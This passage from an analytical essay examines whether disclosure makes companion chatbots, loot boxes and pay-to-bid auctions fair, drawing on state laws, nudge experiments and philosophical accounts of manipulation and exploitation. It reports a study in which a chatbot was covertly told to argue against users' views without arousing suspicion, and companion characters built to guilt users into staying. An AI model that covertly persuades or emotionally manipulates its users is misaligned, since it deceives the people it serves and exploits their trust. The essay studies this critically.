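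De Freitas adds that a needy character gives people a second reason to stay. Besides losing a source of comfort, a user who leaves seems to abandon someone who needs her. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* makes a similar point about bots that appear to depend on a daily visit. If this is right, guilt-inducing farewells should work better on attached users than on strangers. They had no detectable effect on the strangers who talked to Jessie, but nobody has tested them on attached users.

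The objection to these apps depends partly on whether users stay because of sunk costs or attachment. A user who stays because of $240 she can't recover would probably thank someone for pointing out the mistake, but one who stays because she loves her character has not miscalculated anything and may be entirely happy with her reason. Critics therefore can't say that every companion app profits from users' errors, as a pay-to-bid site does. They have a better complaint about control. Faden and Beauchamp required consent to be substantially free of control by others, and a company that has a character beg whenever a user tries to leave is using her affection to make it harder to act on a decision she has already made.

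### What the laws require

Lawmakers have mostly responded by requiring AI disclosure. *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*, by the lawyers Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), compares the laws that American states had passed by September 2026. The laws in New York, California and Hawaii are in force. Those in Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington take effect in 2027.

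| What the company must do | Where |
|---|---|
| Tell users clearly that they are talking to an AI | All twelve states |
| Detect talk of suicide or self-harm and refer users to crisis services | All twelve states |
| Give minors extra protection, generally against sexual content, rewards for prolonged use and emotional manipulation | Ten states, not New York or Rhode Island |
| Keep the chatbot from claiming to be human, whatever the user's age | Washington; several others only for minors |
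| Not offer minors a chatbot that could foreseeably engage in listed harmful interactions | Connecticut |

Only the first of these is a disclosure rule. The others apply even if the company has told users everything. Several states also prohibit chatbots from presenting themselves as mental health professionals.

New York regulates companion apps mainly through disclosure. At least every three hours, an app must tell users that no human is replying to them and that the companion "is unable to feel human emotion," according to *How to signal chatbots aren't human* (Higley, 2026). The state also requires a crisis protocol, but its law has no limits comparable to those other states have adopted on rewards and manipulation for minors.

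California's SB 243 also combines disclosure with a crisis protocol, as Oduro (2026) notes in *Protecting the Public from Chatbot Harms*, but its reminder rules focus on minors. An earlier version, described in a California Assembly committee analysis, would have required reminders every three hours for all users. It would also have required companies to take reasonable steps to prevent rewards at unpredictable intervals, a design requirement they could not meet through disclosure.

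Most of these laws give a sixteen-year-old some protection from a character that begs her to stay, but they give an adult mainly a notice that the character is artificial. An adult in New York could receive her reminder on time, say goodbye an hour later, and still have the character try to make her feel guilty for leaving.

Article 50(1) of the European Union's AI Act similarly requires providers to tell people that they are interacting with an AI system, unless this would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, this duty applies from 2 August 2026. Rauh and colleagues doubt that a single notice is enough for apps whose business depends on long, frequent and intimate conversations. The exception for obvious cases may weaken the duty further, since most people who download an "AI girlfriend" already know that it is an AI.

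### Whether reminders help

A reminder can only correct a belief that someone holds. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that in an experiment on political persuasion, 98% of participants who saw no AI label still knew afterwards that they had talked to a chatbot. Nearly 30% falsely remembered seeing a label. The people who talked to Jessie also knew from the start that she was an AI companion, but the farewell tactics still worked on them. *Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots* (Joshi, Adjagbodjou and Luria, 2026) explains why this is unsurprising. Many of the 37 manipulative designs it lists rely on habits, such as returning a kindness, that people keep even when they know they are talking to a machine.

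The most direct discussion of reminders is a 2026 commentary by public health and media researchers Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo. In Higley's interview, Campos-Castillo says there is no clear evidence that reminders prevent attachment. She says several studies have found strong attachments in people who already knew their companion wasn't human. She and Laestadius think reminders might even backfire. People tend to confide in chatbots because they expect a machine not to judge them or gossip, so a reminder could encourage them to confide more, and confiding usually deepens attachment. A reminder could also upset someone who has no one else to talk to. The researchers worry most that a suicidal user might come to see death as a way to join the character.

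Those reasons for caution come from a commentary, not a trial. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* reports that Laestadius and Campos-Castillo still see a use for reminders in some contexts, if companies word and time them carefully. Nobody knows yet whether New York's rule does good, harm or nothing. To find out, researchers would have to assign regular users at random to different reminders, or to none, and follow them for months.

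Wording may matter because a user can know that a character is artificial and still hold a false belief about it. One of Chen and Hiniker's participants asked her AI boyfriend whether he would find her if he came into the real world. He said yes, and she concluded that "he probably really did love me." Another participant's companion insisted that it "truly existed." A label reading "This is an AI" doesn't contradict either claim. New York's sentence about emotion at least addresses the first woman's belief, although she might give it less weight than what she hears from a companion she talks to every day.

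A notice could also describe the design, for example by telling users that characters often ask them to stay when they say goodbye because longer chats earn the company more money. Many users don't already know this. The notice might make the pleas less persuasive, but the characters would still make them, and a user who is fond of her character might still find them hard to ignore.

### The case for a character who wants company

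Companion apps have a better defence than pay-to-bid auctions, because many users get something they value. The young adults in *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026) liked having someone who was always available and whom they could burden without guilt. Users in *Chatbots as social companions* (2023) considered the relationship good for their social lives, while people who had never used a companion chatbot expected it to be harmful. According to *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025), many members of a large Reddit community treat their companions as an addition to human relationships instead of a replacement.

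Some of the benefits also show up in experiments. De Freitas describes studies in which talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness about as much as talking to a human stranger, and more than watching YouTube. The relief returned each day for a week but did not build up. In one survey, 3% of Replika users said the app had helped prevent them from killing themselves.

Longer and larger studies are less encouraging. Osmonbekov's *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (2026) reports on a four-week experiment with more than 12,000 French adults, which suggests that chatting with a bot may leave people lonelier. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) describes lower well-being among people with small social networks who turn to companions for emotional support. Both findings could be consistent with the reports of comfort,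 because a companion can regularly soothe someone without improving her life overall. But adults are allowed to choose comfort, and outsiders who think a relationship is bad for someone can be wrong.

Users also know more than critics sometimes assume. One of Chen and Hiniker's participants said of his companion, "She actually knows that she's virtual and I also know it myself," but he was still deeply moved by her. People who cry at films also know the characters aren't real. A user may be paying partly for a character who misses her and pleads with her to stay, and she may see little point in one who answers every goodbye with "Okay. That's all for now."

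This defence works best when the user has asked for that kind of character. Joshi and colleagues recommend that companies make role-play and simulated emotion opt-in, and a user who had turned on a "clingy" setting could hardly complain that her character was clingy. The defence is much weaker for users who get the same treatment by default after four messages, as the audit's simulated users did. It also applies only to the fiction. A user who wants a jealous boyfriend in her story has not also asked for an argument when she tries to cancel her subscription, and the company could let her cancel on an ordinary settings page where no character speaks to her.

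## Whether disclosed influence can still be manipulation

A user who switches on a "clingy" setting knows why her character begs her to stay, and it would be odd to say the company has manipulated her. The argument's fifth premise generalizes this to the rule that openly disclosed influence is not manipulation. People who accept the rule tend to believe that anyone who knows about an influence can resist it, which experiments can test. They may also think that manipulation must be hidden, and a dispute over that is about what manipulation is.

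### Nudges with a warning attached

Much of the evidence comes from research on nudges, which change how people encounter their options without removing any or making them much more expensive. The usual example is a default, an option that takes effect unless someone picks another. The philosopher Luc Bovens suggested in 2009 that nudges "typically work best in the dark", and researchers have been testing this ever since.

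Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues (2015), in *Warning*, asked alumni of Carnegie Mellon University and readers of The New York Times to fill in a hypothetical advance directive, a document stating what treatment a person would want if they were dying and too ill to speak. The form covered five treatments, including dialysis and a feeding tube, and already had an answer ticked for each. Participants were randomly given a form that either accepted the treatments to prolong life or declined them for comfort. Half learned about these defaults before they began, and the rest afterwards. Everyone then chose again on a form with nothing ticked.

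| When people learned about the default | Chose comfort after a comfort default | Chose comfort after a life-prolonging default | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| They did not know yet | 46.9% | 30.2% | 17 points |
| Before they began | 50.7% | 41.2% | 10 points |
| After the first form, when choosing again | 47.3% | 36.3% | 11 points |

The warning seems to have weakened the default's effect, but more than half of it remained. People had little reason to treat the ticked boxes as advice, since they also learned from the warning that others were getting the opposite form. But the choices were hypothetical, and among people warned in advance, the effect was statistically significant only for dialysis and for the average of the five treatments.

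In *Can Nudges Be Transparent and Yet Effective?* (2018), Bruns, Kantorowicz-Reznichenko and colleagues gave 214 students in Rotterdam €10 each and asked how much they would contribute to a fund that buys and retires carbon emission permits. One group typed in an amount. The other four saw a button for giving the default of €8 and another for choosing a different amount, and three of these groups also read a message about the default.

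| What the students saw | Average gift | Gave exactly €8 |
|---|---|---|
| No default | €1.67 | 0% |
| Default without a message | €3.24 | 20% |
| Default, with a message that it might influence their decision | €2.49 | 7% |
| Default, with a message that it was there to encourage higher gifts | €2.92 | 15% |
| Default, with both messages | €2.85 | 17% |

The four groups with a default did not differ significantly from one another, but each had only about 40 students, so the study could have missed a real difference. The evidence that the default still raised gifts was weak among students who read only that it might influence them. Mentioning the default's purpose may have helped because many students cared about the climate. A game company would have to write that its default exists to encourage higher spending, and fewer people would sympathise with that purpose.

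*Comparing transparent and covert nudges* (Bruns, Fillon and colleagues, 2025) pooled 23 publications and found that disclosed nudges changed behaviour slightly more than undisclosed ones. Two corrections for publication bias reduced the difference to about zero, but a third increased it. Some of the disclosures were closer to requests than warnings, because they explicitly asked people to help the researchers. About 88% of the results came from defaults, and only two of the studies took place outside a laboratory or an online survey.

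Disclosure may also make little difference because people don't take it in. Michaelsen (2024), in *Transparency and nudging*, points out that in several studies at most about half of the participants could answer a simple multiple-choice question about the disclosure. In another study, 71% of students noticed a default that nobody had disclosed. The "informed" and "uninformed" groups in such experiments may therefore have known nearly the same things.

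Michaelsen's review also describes a few experiments in which disclosure did weaken a nudge, and two are especially relevant to commercial products. One nudge encouraged people to choose a riskier lottery with a bigger prize. The other steered people towards luxury fittings for an apartment, and disclosure reduced their choice of luxury fittings but not of environmentally friendly ones. Perhaps people follow a disclosed nudge when they approve of its aim and resist it when they don't. Two experiments can't establish this, but a loot box is more like a risky lottery than a climate fund, so design disclosure might work better against commercial nudges than it does against nudges on average.

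### Users who can spot the trick

A dark pattern is a design that serves the provider by steering users towards choices they would not otherwise make. Bongard-Blanchy, Rossi and colleagues (2021), in *I am Definitely Manipulated, Even When I am Aware of it*, showed 406 people in the United Kingdom nine screens containing dark patterns and one without any. They told participants that some screens contained elements that might influence them, and 59% identified the dark pattern in at least five of the nine. The researchers then explained each dark pattern and asked participants to rate how likely it was to influence them, from −2 to 2.

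| Design | Correctly identified | Expected influence | Acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hotel page claiming high demand and a limited-time price | 84% | 0.39 | −0.39 |
| A refusal button reading "No thanks, I like wearing lame clothes" | 71% | −0.85 | −0.22 |
| The next episode of a series starting by itself | 49% | 0.72 | 0.74 |

Recognising a trick evidently helps people resist some designs more than others. Most people spotted the tricks in both the hotel page and the insulting button, but they expected only the hotel page to affect them. One explanation is that the insult gives them no reason to click, while someone might really be about to book the last hotel room. Autoplay works even on people who fully understand it, because they have to act to stop it.

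People who identified more of the tricks expected to be slightly less influenced, so recognition may offer some protection. But knowing in general that online designs can influence people made little difference to how much influence they expected. These are people's predictions about themselves, which could be too high or too low. The Swiss students who broke their own bidding limits, for example, had been too optimistic about their self-control.

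### Labels on AI-written arguments

Labeling a message as AI-generated is a weaker test of the premise, because the label identifies the source of the influence but not its aim. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write arguments for four little-discussed policies, such as paying college athletes. They showed the arguments to 1,601 Americans and told each one that an expert AI model had written the message, that a human policy expert had, or nothing about its author. Support for the policies rose by an average of 9.74 points out of 100. The AI label made no significant difference to this gain compared with no label, and the margin of error rules out a reduction of more than about 2 points. Disbelief in the label doesn't explain the result, because 94.6% of the people who saw it accepted that an AI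 was the author.

Other studies have found that labels affect how people respond. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of this research, describes an experiment in which people judged arguments less persuasive when they believed an AI had written them. In another study, people thought an AI adviser was less competent but were just as willing to use its advice. These results are easier to reconcile if we separate what people think of a message from whether it changes their minds. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business's *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?*, participants were more receptive to an opposing view when they thought it came from an AI.

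Gallegos and colleagues' result does not show that the messages manipulated anyone. A sound argument for paying college athletes is just as sound when a machine writes it, so a reader has no obvious reason to reject it on seeing the label. It would be more worrying if people kept following an influence they themselves considered a bad reason to act, as the television viewer does when she watches an episode she had decided to skip.

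### Open and covert persuasion by AI

AI systems have become very good at open argument. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared them with ordinary people, winners of a persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the policy issues, prepared for about eight hours each and could win up to £1,000. Their conversations typically lasted about 14 minutes and moved people's agreement 8.3 points more, on a 100-point scale, than a chat about a neutral topic did. The AI moved it about 4.6 points further than the debaters did. In another experiment, the AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children.

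The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can supply. Debaters wrote 54 words per reply and took about a minute and a half, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had spent about eight hours with a coaching tool built around it. The source of this advantage matters to the dispute about manipulation because giving people relevant information is normally the respectable way to change their minds.

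In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla tested covert persuasion on 3,160 people, who first spent four weeks getting used to a chatbot. For the next eight weeks, a randomly chosen group talked to a version instructed to argue against their position on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever it could without arousing suspicion. This moved opinion by only 0.034 standard deviations, a unit based on how much people's views vary. A single open conversation in a survey experiment moved it by 0.36, about ten times as much.

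The two chatbots differed in more than openness, so this result doesn't show whether openness strengthens persuasion, weakens it or has no effect. People in the survey experiment were certain to have a conversation about basic income, while the covert chatbot had to wait until someone mentioned the economy or the effects of AI on society. The researchers say that such conversations rarely arise naturally. The covert chatbot also had to be subtle, whereas the open one could make its case directly. To isolate the effect of openness, researchers would have to give two groups the same conversation and tell only one of them that the chatbot was trying to change their minds.

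Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, note that most studies of AI persuasion measure attitudes after forcing people to see the message. Outside a study, voters can ignore a political chatbot. A companion app designed to keep users from leaving can reach them more easily, because they raise the subject of leaving themselves when they say goodbye.

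Together, the experiments undermine the idea that people can resist any influence they know about. Disclosure sometimes weakens an influence but often leaves most of it in place, at least for defaults and written arguments. A defender of the premise can still reply that an influence may be effective, and even unwelcome, without being manipulative.

### Manipulation as hidden influence

One participant in Bongard-Blanchy and colleagues' survey wrote about streaming and booking sites, "I am definitely manipulated, even when I am aware of it." Under one prominent account of manipulation, this would not count as manipulation, because the person is aware of the influence.

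Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum set out that account in their 2019 work on online manipulation. They define manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by exploiting her weaknesses as a decision-maker. These weaknesses include cognitive biases that nearly everyone shares and personal ones, such as feeling low on a particular evening. Someone facing a threat knows why she is giving in, and someone who hears an argument can examine it, but a manipulated person thinks she has made up her own mind when somebody else has interfered with how she decided. Once she notices the interference, she can take it into account like any other fact about her situation.

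On this account, the fifth premise is true almost by definition, provided the disclosure makes the person notice the influence. The account also explains what was wrong with the covert chatbot, which argued against people's views while they believed they were using an ordinary assistant. Its influence was clearly hidden, even though it hardly changed anyone's mind.

### Errors and indifference

Other philosophers think that manipulation can happen openly. In an account he first published in 1996, Robert Noggle argues that a manipulator tries to make a person fall short of an ideal for her beliefs, desires or emotions. Ideally, her beliefs fit the evidence, her desires fit what she thinks she has reason to want, and her emotions fit the situation.

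Whether influence is manipulative depends on the influencer's own view of the ideals. A hypochondriac who sincerely frightens a friend about a harmless mole is mistaken, but he isn't manipulating her. A salesman who thinks the mole is harmless and frightens her to sell a cream is manipulating her. He would still be manipulating her if he admitted that fear is good for sales, as long as he was trying to make her more afraid than he thought she should be.

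Michael Klenk argues that manipulators are careless. They choose a method because it works and are indifferent to whether it helps the other person see her reasons. They needn't want her to make a mistake. A sales team that tries a hundred messages and keeps whichever sells the most may have no opinion about whether that message is misleading. Klenk thinks this indifference is enough for manipulation, whether or not the team hides its method.

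### A guilt trip, a game and a magician

Suppose Rosa tells her son Daniel not to worry about her, because she is used to eating alone. Daniel knows that she is trying to make him feel guilty, and Rosa knows that he knows. He cancels his plans and visits her anyway.

Rosa has hidden nothing, so on Susser and colleagues' account she has not manipulated Daniel, though most people would probably say that she has. A defender of the account could reply that Rosa is putting pressure on Daniel, which may be wrong for a different reason. That is a reasonable way to use the words, but a company whose app openly makes users feel guilty must still justify the pressure to show that its product is fair, even if the pressure isn't called manipulation. A defender could also say that the influence is hidden because Daniel doesn't fully understand how guilt affects him. But hardly anyone fully understands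 their own motives, so by that standard no disclosure could be complete.

For Noggle, it matters whether Rosa thinks Daniel deserves to feel guilty. If he visits every week and she considers him a devoted son, she is trying to make him feel an emotion she believes doesn't fit. If she thinks he has neglected her, she may simply be complaining. Klenk would instead ask why she chose the remark, whether to show Daniel that she is lonely or because it always works.

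A game might give players a daily reward for coming back and display the notice "This feature keeps you playing" whenever the reward appears. On the hidden-influence account, this is fine if the player understands the notice and has it in mind when she decides whether to continue. People might agree, judging by how they rated autoplay. Of the nine designs that Bongard-Blanchy and colleagues tested, participants rated autoplay the most influential, and it was the only one they found acceptable on average.

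On Noggle's account, whether the game manipulates players depends on how it keeps them playing. A reward that keeps people playing because they enjoy it needn't lead anyone into error. But if the reward is a number that resets to zero after a missed day, and the designers want players to care about it despite knowing it is worthless, they are trying to create a desire that they think players have no good reason to have. The notice doesn't change that. On Klenk's account, the designers' reason for keeping the feature matters most. If they kept it only because it made people play longer, they are still manipulating players, even though the notice describes the manipulation accurately.

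A magician asks a volunteer to take any card and uses a practised technique to make sure she takes the queen of hearts. She knows a trick is coming, but she thinks her choice is free. All three accounts can treat this as manipulation, since the magician influences her choice secretly, gives her a false belief and isn't trying to help her see reasons. But he doesn't wrong her, because she came wanting to be fooled.

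| | Hidden influence | Noggle | Klenk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guilt trip that both sides recognise | No | Yes, if Rosa thinks the guilt is undeserved | Yes, if she chose the remark only because it works |
| Game with a notice | No, if the player understands the notice and has it in mind | Yes, if the designers want players to care about something they consider worthless | Yes, if they kept the feature only because it prolongs play |
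| Magician | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The magician is the best example for companies because it shows that people can agree in advance to hidden influence. Voinea and colleagues argue that people often use chatbots in a similar way. They draw on the philosopher Kendall Walton's idea that readers of fiction play a game of make-believe, in which a story can move them even though they don't believe it is real. One person who talked to a chatbot imitating someone who had died "just wanted to pretend it was really him". Disclosing that the chatbot is an AI wouldn't tell this user anything new, and it is hard to say that the user was tricked.

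But the volunteer agreed to be tricked only for a few minutes on stage. If the magician used the same skills to take her watch and kept it, she could fairly complain, even though she had bought a ticket to be tricked. A companion app has no set ending, and the company may earn more the longer the user stays. Voinea and colleagues also argue that companies design chatbots to blur the line between fiction and reality, which makes it harder to know what a user has agreed to pretend.

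None of the accounts is entirely satisfactory. The hidden-influence account has to excuse Rosa. Noggle's excuses anyone who sincerely holds a bad standard, including a designer who believes a daily streak is worth caring about. His account is also hard to apply to an AI system that picked up a guilt-inducing line in training, unless we look at the aims of the company that keeps using it. Klenk's account is easier to apply here, because the company kept a line that worked without caring why. But it also seems to condemn a café that plays slow music because customers then stay for another coffee. The debaters in Hackenburg and colleagues' study chose positions they expected to argue persuasively, so they might count as manipulators too.

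Klenk could accept these results and add that manipulation is often harmless. Calling a product manipulative would then be much weaker evidence that it wrongs its users, and a critic would still have to explain why it does. The open guilt trip is still a strong reason to reject the fifth premise as a general rule. Disclosure removes the wrong of concealment, which was the main problem with the covert chatbot, but not the wrong of deliberately exploiting someone's weakness, which is the subject of most complaints about pay-to-bid auctions and pleading companions.

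### Whether a biased choice can count as consent

A more radical objection is that a biased choice may not be valid consent at all, even if nobody has manipulated the person who made it. The argument comes from research on framing effects, in which people choose differently when they receive the same information in different words. The philosopher Jason Hanna developed it in a 2011 paper about consent. It runs roughly as follows:

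1. A woman agrees to an operation after her surgeon tells her that 90% of patients survive it. She would have refused if he had told her that 10% die.
2. The two descriptions are equally informative, so neither has a better claim to be the right one.
3. Her agreement under one description suggests that she has waived her right against the operation, but her disposition to refuse under the other suggests that she has not.
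4. Nothing else about her choice breaks the tie.
5. Her agreement therefore can't settle whether the surgeon may operate.

Hanna accepts the conclusion. He argues that when a patient's choice depends on the frame in this way, her consent is irrelevant to whether the surgeon may go ahead, and the surgeon needs some other justification.

The third step is the easiest to resist. Consent is something a person does, and we don't normally treat it as invalid because she would have acted differently in other circumstances. A man who accepts a dinner invitation in a good mood has accepted it, even if he would have refused an hour earlier. A defender of Hanna could reply that the man's mood is his own, while the surgeon chose the words. That is fair, but it makes the surgeon's conduct the problem rather than the patient's disposition.

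Another worry is that the argument would invalidate almost all consent, since every choice has to be presented in some wording and order, and nobody knows which of their own choices would be different under another. But Hanna's argument applies only to people who would actually switch, and the advance-directive experiment gives a rough idea of how many that might be. Before people knew about the defaults, answers on the two forms differed by 17 percentage points, so at least 17 in every 100 answers would have been different on the other form. This still leaves a doctor in a difficult position, because she can't tell which answers would have changed.

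In a 2016 paper, Eric Chwang defends a more moderate view by comparing framing effects with ignorance. A patient's consent may be invalid if she doesn't know about a serious risk. People are often ignorant, but nobody concludes from this that consent is worthless, since doctors can usually tell patients what they need to know. Chwang argues that if ignorance can invalidate consent, framing effects can too, and that the remedy in both cases is to remove the problem. The surgeon could tell the woman that 90 of every 100 patients survive and 10 die, then ask what she wants.

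The comparison is persuasive, but the remedy has to work. Loewenstein and colleagues tested a similar one by telling people about the default and letting them choose again on a blank form. The gap between the groups shrank from 17 points to 11. The remaining gap may be there because people wanted to be consistent with their earlier answers, or because the default had led them to think of good reasons for the option it favoured. In the second case, their final answers may have been sound, so it is hard to tell when a bias has gone.

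Chwang's remedy is harder still to apply to sunk costs. A bidder who has spent $90 might quit at once if she had spent nothing, but however the site describes her position, she has still spent the money. The site could refund it, or let her decide again the next day, when she may care less about having spent it.

A narrower version of the argument avoids casting doubt on nearly everybody's consent. Bromwich and Millum objected to researchers who control a volunteer's decision by hiding a known risk. Someone who chooses a frame because it will produce a "yes" arguably does something similar. That would include a company that tested both versions to see which one got more people to agree, but not a doctor who happens to mention survival first.

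A company may even know how many of its sales depend on how an offer is worded. Suppose it shows two versions of an offer to similar groups of players, and 12% buy from the first but only 9% from the second. If both versions contain the same information, the company has good evidence that at least a quarter of the first version's buyers would not have bought with the other wording. It can't tell which buyers these are, but it chose the wording that persuaded them, so it is in a poor position to cite their agreement as proof that the deal was fair.

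### What design disclosure would have to tell users

To satisfy the hidden-influence account, a company would have to disclose that a feature is designed to influence users, what it is designed to get them to do, and how it works. Michaelsen suggests that the first two are the core of any disclosure meant to counter manipulation. Because the account is also concerned with exploited weaknesses, there is good reason to explain how the feature works too. A notice beside a loot box might read, "We show this offer after a near miss because players are more likely to buy then."

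The disclosure would have to appear with the offer. A player who read about the feature when she installed the game a year ago probably isn't thinking about it after a near miss. But Bongard-Blanchy and colleagues caution that people stop noticing warnings they see repeatedly, so the company would need to vary the notice and ask players questions to check that they understood it. If half of them didn't, as in several experiments Michaelsen reviewed, the influence would still be hidden from that half.

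Chwang's account of consent would also require the company to show the player her chances of winning and losing together, before she decides, and preferably without a preselected button. If tests showed that the wording still made a large difference to players' decisions, the company could ask her to confirm the purchase later on a neutral screen, before taking her money.

On Noggle's account, no notice is enough by itself if the designers still intend the feature to lead players into error. A notice that earlier draws don't improve the odds would directly address one such error, if players saw it before paying for another draw. If the company found that most players read the notice, agreed with it and still bought another draw because of the money they had already lost, it would have to change the feature. It could no longer keep the feature for the sake of those sales and claim that it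 didn't want players to make that mistake.

On Klenk's account, it matters how the company chose the notice, because a disclosure can itself be a sales technique. In one study that Michaelsen describes, the disclosure message had a slightly larger effect on behaviour than the default it disclosed. A company could test ten truthful notices and publish the one that reduced sales the least, or even increased them. To satisfy Klenk, it would have to choose the notice that best helped players see their reasons for and against buying, and apply the same standard to the feature. An outsider couldn't tell from the screen whether the company had done so, but might be able to tell from its test records.

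## Whether an agreed deal can still be exploitative

Suppose a company's users understand the terms and can leave when they like, and its notices describe its features honestly, as the earlier premises require. The argument's last premise is that a deal people validly agree to is not unfair. Many philosophers reject this premise because they think a person can agree to a deal, gain from it and still have good grounds for complaint.

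Exploiting someone here means taking unfair advantage of her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001) discusses a hiker who is lost in the desert and meets a man selling water at $1,000 a bottle. She agrees to the price and is far better off than if he had walked past. The philosopher Alan Wertheimer, whose 1996 book shaped much of the debate, argued that exploitation can benefit both sides like this. The hiker gains from the deal, but less than she would have from a fair one.

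### What makes an advantage unfair

An equal split of the gains is a poor test of whether a deal is fair. If the hiker values her life at $1 million, she gains about $999,000 from the sale and the seller gains about $1,000, so this test would imply that she is exploiting him.

Wertheimer instead compared the price with what the goods would fetch in a competitive market where nobody was badly informed or under undue pressure. Kuyumcuoğlu explains in *Reassessing the Exploitation Charge* that this test depends only on the terms of the deal, not on how rich the two parties are. Pay-to-bid auctions do badly on it. Swoopo's bidders together paid 51% more than an item was worth, which well-informed bidders would have done only for fun. The test is harder to apply to a loot box, since only one company can sell a particular game's swords, and an extra copy costs it almost nothing to make. The test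 also requires distinguishing undue pressure from ordinary pressure, since nobody thinks a shop wrongs someone who will pay more for a sandwich because she forgot her lunch.

John Locke thought a merchant could charge the going rate, even in a town short of food, but could not charge one captain 5,000 pounds for a 100-pound anchor just because his ship was in distress. A game that raised its prices for players who had already spent a lot would be doing something similar. *Heavy spenders in digital games* (Meschik, Hammer and colleagues, 2026) mentions industry patents for adjusting prices to earlier spending, though it says that what companies actually do is hard to verify.

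A rival view focuses on vulnerability. Robert Goodin argued that people have a duty to protect the vulnerable, whatever the source of their weakness, and that exploiters instead take advantage of that weakness. DiPaola and Calo, in *Socio-Digital Vulnerability*, add that it is wrong to make people vulnerable in order to take advantage of them. They think anyone can be vulnerable at times, including an adult just after a trauma. They imagine a companion app that encourages flirting, then offers erotic chat as a paid extra late at night, when users are most susceptible. The price might be ordinary, so Wertheimer's test could miss what is wrong. Richard Arneson objects that a sandwich seller also profits from a customer's hunger, so using a weakness can't be wrong unless something else about the deal is unfair.

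Other philosophers emphasize disrespect. Jonathan Wolff writes that an exploiter uses someone's circumstances without properly treating her as an end in herself. A designer who noticed that a player had lost control of her spending and sent her a special offer in response would fit this description well. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Wolff's account still relies on fairness to explain what counts as disrespect. It is therefore closer to Wertheimer's account than it first appears, but it draws attention to what the company knew when it made the offer.

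### Whether consent cancels the unfairness

Ferguson (2024) gives the best defence of the sixth premise in *Exploitation's grounding problem*. He had an old smartwatch worth about $75 and thought of selling it to a neighbour for $20, but gave it away instead. He argues that if he may sell the watch for a fair price and may also give it away, it would be odd if he couldn't validly agree to a price in between.

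One might reply that a seller who accepts $20 from a neighbour is partly giving a gift, while a seller who accepts $20 because she can't get more isn't. Ferguson answers that the buyer often can't tell which is true, so whether he wronged the seller would depend on a motive he couldn't know. This argument is more convincing for neighbours than for a company that has records of what made thousands of customers pay.

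Ferguson also points out that we accept people's consent when they buy lottery tickets and cigarettes, which tend to leave them worse off. If valid consent can excuse a harmful sale, it can surely excuse one that merely gives the buyer too small a share of the gains.

Whether an agreed deal is exploitative then depends on what makes consent valid. Ferguson thinks that consent is invalidated by fraud and by pressure that interferes with deliberation, as when a used-car salesman hurries a customer into bad terms. In the desert case, Ferguson says, the seller has a duty to rescue the hiker, so threatening to leave her there is coercion. A game company has no duty to supply swords, so a critic who accepts this account has to show that the game's pressure led players into mistakes.

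A company that accepts Ferguson's defence therefore faces a problem under either account of valid consent. If valid consent requires freedom from such mistakes, the sixth premise is plausible, but the company can't show that a customer's consent was valid just by stating the terms. If valid consent requires only that the customer saw the price and clicked, the hiker's purchase is a good reason to reject the premise.

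### Whether no deal would have been better

After a hurricane, a man drives into town and sells generators at three times the usual price. Nobody would have blamed him for staying at home, and his customers are glad he came, so it seems odd to say he behaved worse than the people who did nothing.

Philosophers call the principle behind this the non-worseness claim. Suppose one party is free not to deal with the other at all. If a deal benefits both, both consent to it and it harms no outsider, making it can't be morally worse than not making it. A game company is free not to sell loot boxes, so if players benefit from them, it apparently does nothing worse by selling them than by never making the game.

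Most writers on exploitation doubt the claim. A common reply is that some duties begin only when people choose to deal with each other. A man needn't employ a cleaner, but if he does, he must pay her fairly. The reply is intuitive, but it doesn't explain how the cleaner can have a complaint about a job she prefers to having none.

Pay-to-bid auctions raise a simpler problem, which is whether both sides benefit at all. The better test for a bidder is whether the deal was worth its cost to her at the true odds. Her expecting to gain doesn't settle this, because victims of fraud also expect to gain. Nor does whether she wins, because people can lose bets that were well worth taking. A beginner on Swoopo could expect to lose about 60 cents of each 75-cent bid, or about $60 over 100 bids. Unless she got at least $60 worth of fun, she would have been better off if the site had not existed, and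 the non-worseness claim doesn't apply.

An agreed deal is easier to defend against the charge of exploitation when users benefit from it, as when a companion app gives them real comfort for their money. A critic of that app has to argue that the company owes its users the same comfort without messages pleading with them to stay.

The distinction also matters for regulation. Banning the $1,000 bottle of water could leave the hiker with nothing to drink, which is a serious objection to many rules against exploitation. But stopping someone from making a bet she wrongly thinks is good leaves her with more money on average.

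### Why an honest competitor may not win

Even if customers lose from these deals, an honest competitor may be unable to attract them by explaining how. Gabaix and Laibson show why in *Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets*, where this can happen even when advertising is free. In their model, companies sell a main product and an extra whose price they hide. Naive customers choose by the main price alone, while sophisticated customers anticipate the extra and make some effort to avoid it.

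Their introductory example is a hotel, and a version with both kinds of guest shows how the money moves. A room costs $100 to provide. Extras such as parking and telephone calls cost the hotel nothing, but guests who haven't planned ahead pay $40 for them. Avoiding them takes $10 worth of trouble. If 60% of guests are naive, competition pushes the room price down to

$100 − 0.6 × $40 = $76.

| Guest | Pays the hotel | Trouble of avoiding extras | Total cost to the guest | Hotel's gain or loss |
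|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | $116 | $0 | $116 | +$16 |
| Sophisticated | $76 | $10 | $86 | −$24 |
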